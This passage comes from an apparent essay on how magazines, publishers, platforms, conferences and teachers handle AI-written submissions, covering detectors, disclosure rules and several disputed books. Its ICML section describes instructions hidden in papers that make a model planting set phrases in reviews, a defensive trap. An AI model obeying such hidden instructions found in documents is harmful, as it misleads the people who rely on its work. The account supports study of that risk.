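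But honest writers also have poor odds. If a writer's chance of acceptance were 1.21%, the share of Clarkesworld's submissions that reach the second round, she could expect to earn an average of $5.81 per submission, and a $5 fee would take most of it. The fee would also be much harder for some writers to afford than others, and Clarkesworld received work from 133 countries in 2025. Stenberg has similar objections to charging people who report flaws, and adds that refunds and international payments would create more work. He lowered R instead, by ending curl's rewards.

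Limits on submissions ration the reader's time directly. curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests (proposed code changes), whether or not the changes were made with AI. How much a limit helps depends on how many submissions each person sends. A limit of one per person would cut our editor's 3,000 submissions to 570 if 270 people had each sent her ten AI stories, but it would make no difference if 2,700 people had sent one each. Limits also fail when people can easily open new accounts.

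A magazine can instead accept work only at certain times of year. When machine-written submissions surged in 2023, Clarke heard from other editors that well-known magazines that were always open were getting far more of them than magazines with short submission windows or lower pay. Short windows may help less if more magazines close for most of the year, because spammers will have fewer places to send their stories.

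curl's disclosure policy also asks people to explain a problem briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. A reporter may still use AI to find the flaw. This is a sensible rule, because it costs her a few minutes and saves every maintainer who reads the report from working through hundreds of lines.

Editors can give priority to people who have sent good work before. Stenberg suspects curl will eventually need to rely more on reporters' records, including how they have behaved towards other projects. But a record can be a poor guide to ability. In Galdin and Silbert's model, workers' reputation on the site and everything else employers could observe, apart from proposals and bids, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will fall back on authors' names and universities, which would undo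 some of the benefit AI has brought to researchers who write in a second language. New writers have no record, and Clarke puts up with reading the queue of suspicious submissions himself because he wants unknown writers to be able to reach the magazine.

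## What each approach costs in creative and informational work

The drawbacks of each approach depend on what the recipient wants the work for. Judging submissions by quality alone suits Stenberg, who wants to hear about real flaws in curl however someone found them. But it would defeat the purpose of Clarke's magazine, which is to publish stories written by people.

### Four reasons to want a work

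Someone with a sick tomato plant wants something useful, a remedy that works. A teacher marking coursework wants evidence of a student's ability. Someone reading a reference or an opinion column wants a particular person's word that they believe the claims and have some basis for them. An insurer who asks for a photograph of a dented car wants a record of an event.

A review of a kettle can be clear, detailed and even correct, but it is worthless as a review if the reviewer never used the kettle. In the US, according to Barnes & Thornburg, a Federal Trade Commission rule bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, with penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation.

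| What the recipient wants | Case | Lost by judging only quality | Lost by policing origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful object | A report of a security flaw in curl | Little, apart from the time it takes to check | Real flaws, because nearly all recent reports involved AI |
| Evidence of ability | A Trinidadian pupil's coursework | Any assurance that she can do the work herself | Marks, when she adds mistakes to get past an AI checker |
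| A person's word | An investor's newspaper column, written with AI | Any assurance that he thought the argument through | A sound argument from someone who writes badly |
| A record of an event | A photograph showing that someone has cleared a fire hazard | The truth, because the edited picture looks flawless | Genuine photographs that a detector wrongly flags |

Many works serve more than one purpose. A commuter may want only a gripping story from a novel, while another reader admires the novelist's skill. The publisher wants the exclusive right to sell the book, which depends on a person having written it.

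### A crime novel and its drafts

In the summer of 2026 Minotaur Books, part of the publisher Macmillan, beat 13 other bidders for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry who had never published a novel. The deal covered two books. *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions (This week in books)* (Bransford, 2026) puts its value at $2.5 million, citing the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. Other reports range from $2 million to $4 million.

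On 29 July Falade's agents withdrew the book. They told publishers they could no longer confirm how it had "evolved from origin to completion", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). The agents say they had asked Falade whether he used AI and believed him when he said he hadn't. When they asked again after an editor raised doubts, parts of his account changed.

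Falade denies that AI wrote any of the book. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development. He says he used an AI model on his own computer only for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body. He also says nobody asked him about the rumours, which contradicts his agents' account. Falade, who is Black, objects to what he calls a "troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work can't be his own.

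People often connect the collapse with Pangram. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) mentions that the detector has been credited with helping to end a lucrative book deal, presumably this one. But the agent Marc Gerald says the agency never ran a detector. Some trade publications said they ran the manuscript through Pangram, and Falade says a journalist tested it without his consent. The journalist reported 46 em dashes and 18 constructions of the form "not X, but Y", which are very weak evidence about who wrote a novel.

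A better detector might not have saved the deal, since the reason the agents gave was Falade's changing account of how he wrote the manuscript. His drafts were more relevant than a detector's result. Niumata, a literary agent, refuses to represent AI-written fiction, but in *The $2.5 Million Question* she wants publishers to treat a Pangram score only as a reason to ask for drafts and dated files. Paying an independent reader to spend a week with Falade's drafts would have cost very little compared with the advance.

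Plagiarism Today doubts that agents would give up a commission of at least $300,000 unless they had serious reservations about the book. That is fair, but an agency also needs editors to trust the next manuscript it sends them, so it could have good commercial reasons to withdraw a book over doubts it couldn't confirm.

Fourteen publishers had wanted the novel, and its text didn't change on 29 July, so on the merit view it was just as good the next day. If Falade is telling the truth, an innocent writer lost a rare opportunity because of suspicion about the novel's origin.

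### The right a publisher buys

American copyright protects only what a person created, according to the US Copyright Office's registration guidance of March 2023. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the case didn't settle how much human work a partly AI-generated text needs to qualify for copyright.

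The Office's 2025 report deals with that question more directly. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) summarises the report as saying that AI-generated content can be protected only if a person contributed "sufficient expressive elements", and that writing prompts alone isn't enough. An earlier example is the Office's 2023 decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic whose author wrote the text but made the pictures with Midjourney. The Office protected her text and her arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

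A novel partly written by AI would probably get similar treatment. A rival couldn't legally reprint the whole book but might be free to copy the passages a model wrote. Plagiarism Today warns that a publisher could pay millions for a book that anyone may copy, though it calls this an extreme example. If Falade used a model only for research, as he says, that shouldn't affect the copyright in the sentences he wrote. Copyright doesn't protect facts about chemistry anyway.

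Text needs a human author to get copyright protection, and its quality makes no difference. A publisher that judged manuscripts only by quality could pay for rights it didn't fully receive. It doesn't have to ban AI to avoid this, but it does need authors to say honestly which passages a model wrote. They are less likely to do that if admitting to any AI use ends the deal.

One literary agent's story suggests that this happens. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek news site To Vima, Emma Dries turned down a nonfiction writer who admitted using AI often, though only for inspiration. Dries had been excited about the work, and she expects the writer to find another agent, who may never ask about AI use.

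### Other disputed books

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one. The *New York Times* had approached Hachette with evidence of AI use, but Hachette says it decided before the *Times* article appeared, according to *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026). The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that a test by Pangram's founder suggested 78% of the text was AI-generated.

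Ballard denies using AI herself. She says an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier, self-published version used it (University of Liverpool, *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, 2026). If so, Pangram could be right about the text and Ballard could still be telling the truth about what she did. Hachette would have a copyright problem whether Ballard or the acquaintance used AI.

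Readers had complained about the prose in *Shy Girl* for months. *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (Publishers Weekly, 2026) quotes the magazine's reviewer, who found that the novel "doesn't have much new to say". A publisher that judged strictly by quality might never have bought it. But *Shy Girl* was self-published and already had an audience, which is often why publishers buy such novels.

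Simon & Schuster made the opposite decision about *Daggermouth*, a bestselling dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe. A researcher had run the book through Pangram, and *The Atlantic* reported that it had hallmarks of AI use. Wolfe denied using AI. The publisher stood by her, saying that nobody should draw conclusions about a writer's work from tools that produce false positives. The two publishers may have had different evidence, but *Daggermouth*'s strong sales may also have influenced the decision. A new writer can't easily tell from these cases what would happen to her if a detector flagged her book.

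Steven Rosenbaum said in the acknowledgments of *The Future of Truth* that he had used language models. The *New York Times* then found quotations in the book that AI had made up. An editor who had checked the quotations against their sources would have found the problem without a detector, whereas asking about the book's origin wouldn't have caught it.

### A prize run on trust

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. Its judges chose "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, as the Caribbean winner, and the literary magazine *Granta* published it. Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, then ran the story through the AI-text detector Pangram, which scored it 100% AI.

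Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. *Granta* gave the story to Claude, which concluded that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided. Nazir insists that he wrote it and calls detectors completely unreliable. He told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and does little editing by keyboard. Given the results described earlier, his claim about detectors is too strong, but none of those tests covered dictated Caribbean fiction.

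The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, stood by Nazir, saying it must rely on "the principle of trust" until a reliable detection tool exists that also suits unpublished fiction. This protects honest entrants from false accusations but leaves dishonest ones with little to fear. If a dishonest entrant wins, the writer who would otherwise have won loses the prize without ever knowing it.

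Judging the story on its merits would still have led to an argument. The judges praised its "lyrical precision", while the Booker Prize winner Marlon James mocked a line in which a girl "smiled like sunrise over a sink". James and other critics knew about the accusation when they attacked the story, but the judges didn't when they chose it. The line about the sink would be hard to defend whoever wrote it, but the labelling experiments found that such knowledge alone can lower a reader's opinion.

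Prize judges can check the winners much more easily than all the entrants. The Commonwealth prize has five regional winners, so talking to each for an hour about how the story developed would take one working day. Some honest writers are bad at explaining themselves, but the judges would at least hear from them before people online did.

The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival bars entrants to its contest from using tools based on language models to generate, edit, revise, summarise or otherwise help prepare a story. This rule is clearer than most because it leaves no argument about how much help is too much. But it also stops someone writing in a second language from using such a tool to check their grammar, which the festival would struggle to detect.

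### Certificates of human authorship

Writers can also try to show that they didn't use AI before anyone accuses them of it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "human authored" mark on a book after signing a statement. The Reuters Institute reports that the No AI Movement offers a free declaration and a paid certificate that involves an audit, and that Books by People sells memberships to publishers.

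ProudlyHuman combines declarations with detectors. It charges applicants a fee and verifies their email addresses and phone numbers. A human reviewer looks at unclear cases, and applicants can appeal. When a text fails, the company says only that it couldn't confirm human authorship. It also checks that the published version matches the one it approved.

A signed statement gives readers somebody to blame if it is false, but a dishonest author can sign it as easily as an honest one. Adding detectors makes lying harder but reintroduces the detectors' mistakes. If certificates become common, readers may also start to suspect books without one, including those by authors who couldn't afford it.

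These marks do suit readers who want a person's achievement as well as a good story. Such a reader loses something if a shop sells her an AI novel without telling her, even if she enjoys it. A truthful label lets her avoid that loss, and the shop can still sell AI novels to customers who want them.

### Substack's scan button

On 21 July 2026 Substack added a button that lets readers scan posts, notes and comments of more than 100 words with Pangram, which estimates how much AI was involved. According to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content*, writers can test drafts before publishing, and flag or remove results they think are wrong. They can also add a "How I make this" statement describing their methods.

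Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, objects when readers unknowingly give their attention to something with no human thought behind it, which he calls "Claudefishing". Writer's Guide's *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* quotes him as writing that the "core problem is not people using AI, or the quality of its output".

But Pangram examines wording, which is poor evidence of how much thought went into a piece. The "How I make this" statement addresses Best's complaint more directly because writers can use it to explain who had the ideas. It relies on writers being honest, though, and those who admit to using AI may lose readers.

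Critics mostly worry about false accusations. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*, the ghostwriter Alice Lemee says that one false accusation can damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Tech Trenches complains that the result attaches to the writer, who is harmed if the scan is wrong. Niumata reports that Kathleen Schmidt, a publishing veteran, ran her own newsletter through Pangram and got a result of 80% AI, although she had written every word.

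Tony Stubblebine, who runs the rival platform Medium, goes further and says detectors don't work, but the evidence is against him for text pasted straight from a chatbot. His better argument is that people who use humanizers will escape detection while real writers suffer, although Substack may benefit mainly from catching people who don't use one.

Even a very low error rate matters to someone who publishes often. Suppose a writer posts 600 notes and articles a year without AI, readers scan all of them, and the detector wrongly flags a share f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is

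1 − (1 − f)⁶⁰⁰

| False positive rate | Chance of at least one false flag in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.0041% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 45% |

Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% for its newest version, but the rate may be higher for short notes, as it was for short restaurant reviews in the Chicago test. Errors probably aren't independent, so most writers would have a lower risk than the table suggests, while a few whose prose resembles a chatbot's would face repeated accusations.

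Writers can turn scanning off, but readers then see the message "AI detection unavailable". If most honest writers leave it on, readers may take that message as an admission of AI use.

### Columns, news reports and photographs

In 2026 the economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from the AI detector Pangram for a *Wall Street Journal* guest column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who then admitted using AI to write it. He compared using AI to using a calculator and said he had vetted the piece and stood by every word, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI detectors can't solve the problem they were built for*.

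The paper's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended him. Gigot asks whether a column contains the contributor's original argument, and whether that person has the standing and credibility to make it. This rule concerns where the argument came from, not who wrote the sentences. It suits most readers of a column by a famous investor, who want to know what he thinks. But a model can also supply the argument, and neither the finished column nor a detector can show whether it did. An editor can find out more by asking the contributor to defend the argument on the phone.

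News reports need a stricter rule because someone has to gather the facts. In August 2023, the Associated Press told staff not to use generative AI to create publishable content and to treat its output as unvetted source material. It also barred them from using AI to add or remove anything in a photograph. An editor can check a model's paragraph against a reporter's notes, but often has nothing to check an altered picture against.

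A newsroom that bans AI text spends more time on routine stories, which a model could draft from a reporter's good notes. Audiences may not insist on a ban. In a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, a third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article.

Enforcing such a ban against an individual reporter is difficult. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, had AI write 588 texts with features he had found to confuse Pangram, such as rhyme, repetition and archaic language. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. News articles rarely use rhyme or archaic language, so this result is weak evidence of how Pangram performs on them. Mantzarlis thinks Pangram is probably reliable for measuring a newsroom's whole output, but he worries about its use in individual cases. He suggests that an editor who suspects a reporter of using AI should run several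 detectors, compare the text with the reporter's older articles, and ask about the reporting and the document's history.

### Human review under Article 50(4)

European law takes a position close to Gigot's. Since August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required publishers to disclose when AI generated or manipulated a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This duty applies to organisations that use AI systems, while the marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to the companies that provide them.

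According to Barnes & Thornburg, the topics that the European Commission counts include politics, public services, justice, health, consumer safety and the environment, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments open to public debate. An ordinary shoe advertisement falls outside the rule, and most novels would too.

The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a company that publishes an AI-written article about a vaccine's side effects has to tell readers that AI wrote it, unless someone such as a doctor has checked the claims and the company takes editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg say that a grammar check isn't enough, and that a publisher needs to be able to show that a real review took place.

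This rule is sensible for readers who want reliable information, and it gives publishers a reason to check AI text, because checking lets them avoid a label that could make readers trust them less. According to figures cited by Fast Company Middle East, 94% of readers want to know when a writer has used AI, but 42% trust an article less when they see such a notice.

The exemption does less for readers who want something a person wrote. Druckenmiller's column would probably qualify, since he and an editor reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, so his readers would see no label. An editor can also review an article properly and still miss an invented quotation. Because the law lets reviewed AI text go unlabelled, a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the article.

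A publisher has to disclose deepfakes even after human review, although the duty is lighter for obvious art, satire or fiction. This stricter rule is reasonable because people often take a realistic video as a record of an event, and an editor's approval doesn't change whether the event happened.

### Wikipedia and Google Search

Some rules avoid the question of origin by relying on signs that nobody checked the work. In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an AI-written page without the usual discussion if it has signs that no human reviewed it. These signs are references to works that don't exist, citations that make no sense, and text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article".

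An editor can see any of these without a detector, and an author accused of citing a nonexistent book can respond by producing it. A page that only sounds like a chatbot doesn't qualify. The drawback is that a fluent AI article can pass if its sources are real, even if none of them supports what it says. Volunteers then have to read the sources, which takes far longer than generating the article did.

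In March 2026 Wikipedia went further and banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for translation and basic copyediting of their own text. The ban saves volunteers from debating each case on its merits, but it also forbids a careful expert from having a model draft an article, even if she checks every line.

Google Search's spam policy forbids "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users. The policy applies "no matter how it's created", so it covers 10,000 useless pages written by paid workers but not one good AI-assisted guide. Google announced the policy in March 2024 alongside changes to its ranking system, and later said that people were seeing 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results. That figure is Google's own, and it doesn't separate the effect of the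 policy from that of the ranking changes.

Judging pages by quality suits a search engine because most people who look up how to bleed a radiator want useful instructions. It works less well for someone searching for first-hand accounts of an illness. A page of accounts from invented patients could be helpful, original and well written, so a rule against low-value pages might not catch it.

### Papers and peer reviews

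Most academic publishers don't allow an AI tool to be listed as an author but do allow some AI help with writing. Readers can use a correct result no matter who wrote it up, but they also rely on the authors' word that they ran the experiments. A journal therefore has good reason to care more about invented data than about English polished by AI.

A peer review is closer to pure testimony. The editor asked a particular expert because she wanted that person's judgement, and she could have asked a chatbot herself. Many conferences still let reviewers use a model to polish their English, but the study of such policies mentioned earlier found that detectors can't currently enforce this rule.

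In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a trap instead. It assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that told a model to include particular phrases in its review. If a reviewer under the ban pasted the paper into a chatbot and submitted the answer, those phrases could appear in the review. The organisers checked the flagged reviews by hand, then rejected 497 papers connected with reviewers who had broken the ban.

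The trap gave much stronger evidence than a judgement about style, and it was unlikely to catch somebody who wrote her own review and used a model only to correct the grammar. But the rejections had nothing to do with the papers' quality, and some of the co-authors had presumably done nothing wrong. The trap will catch fewer people now that reviewers know to look for hidden text.

### Whether the student learned

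A teacher assigns essays on the causes of the First World War because a student who writes a good one has usually read and thought about the subject, not because she needs the essays. A model can now produce a good essay without the student doing either, so the essay's quality no longer shows what the student learned.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better on the practice problems, and did not do significantly worse on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the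 ordinary chatbot was helping students learn.

This also counts against judging students by whether they used AI. Both chatbot groups used it, but only one learned less. A detector could at best have identified the AI text, which would not have shown who had learned.

Human markers do badly at catching AI work unaided. In a 2024 study at the University of Reading, Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the AI answers, and the AI answers got higher grades on average than real students' work.

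Detectors would probably have caught many of those answers, but they can also lead students to make their work worse. In one second-hand account, a Trinidadian secondary school student told an acquaintance of a Global Voices writer that her coursework has to stay below a certain AI percentage. If she hands in a perfect paper, the checker flags it as AI, so she says she adds errors on purpose and loses marks for them.

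The main alternatives take more staff time. The estimates below are for 120 students, allowing five minutes for each draft history and 15 minutes for each conversation.

| Method | What a good result supports | Main weakness | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The wording is probably the student's | Misses disguised text and may flag permitted polishing | Minutes, plus following up flags |
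| Supervised writing | The student can write about the subject unaided | Doesn't test long research or revision, and is hard on slow writers | A few hours in an exam room |
| Draft history | The essay developed over time | A student can retype a chatbot's text | 10 hours |
| Oral questions | The student understands the work | Nerves and spoken fluency affect the result | 30 hours |

Supervised writing gives the clearest evidence of unaided ability. But if a course is meant to teach students to find and weigh sources over three weeks, a two-hour exam doesn't test that skill. Oral questions about a researched essay work better. Jarrel de Matas, an assistant professor at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that when he judged medical residents' case reports, some of their presentations fell short of the writing. That gap doesn't prove a model wrote the reports, but an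 assessor couldn't have seen it from the reports alone.

A teacher can save time by questioning a random fifth of the class about each essay. For 120 students, that takes six hours. A student who cheats on all five essays in a course has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being questioned at least once. Because students are chosen at random, an invitation to talk isn't an accusation.

Students also need to learn to work with AI. Creel (2026), in *Faculty are right that AI output is mediocre. They're wrong about why*, argues that experts get better work from a model than novices because experts can see what is wrong with its drafts. He wants some assignments to exclude AI so that students develop that judgement, and others to require students to direct a model and correct its output. He offers no measured results, but the Turkish experiment supports his worry about students who get answers too easily.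 For the assignments that use AI, a teacher could mark the finished work on its quality, then have each student find the faults in a flawed AI draft under supervision.
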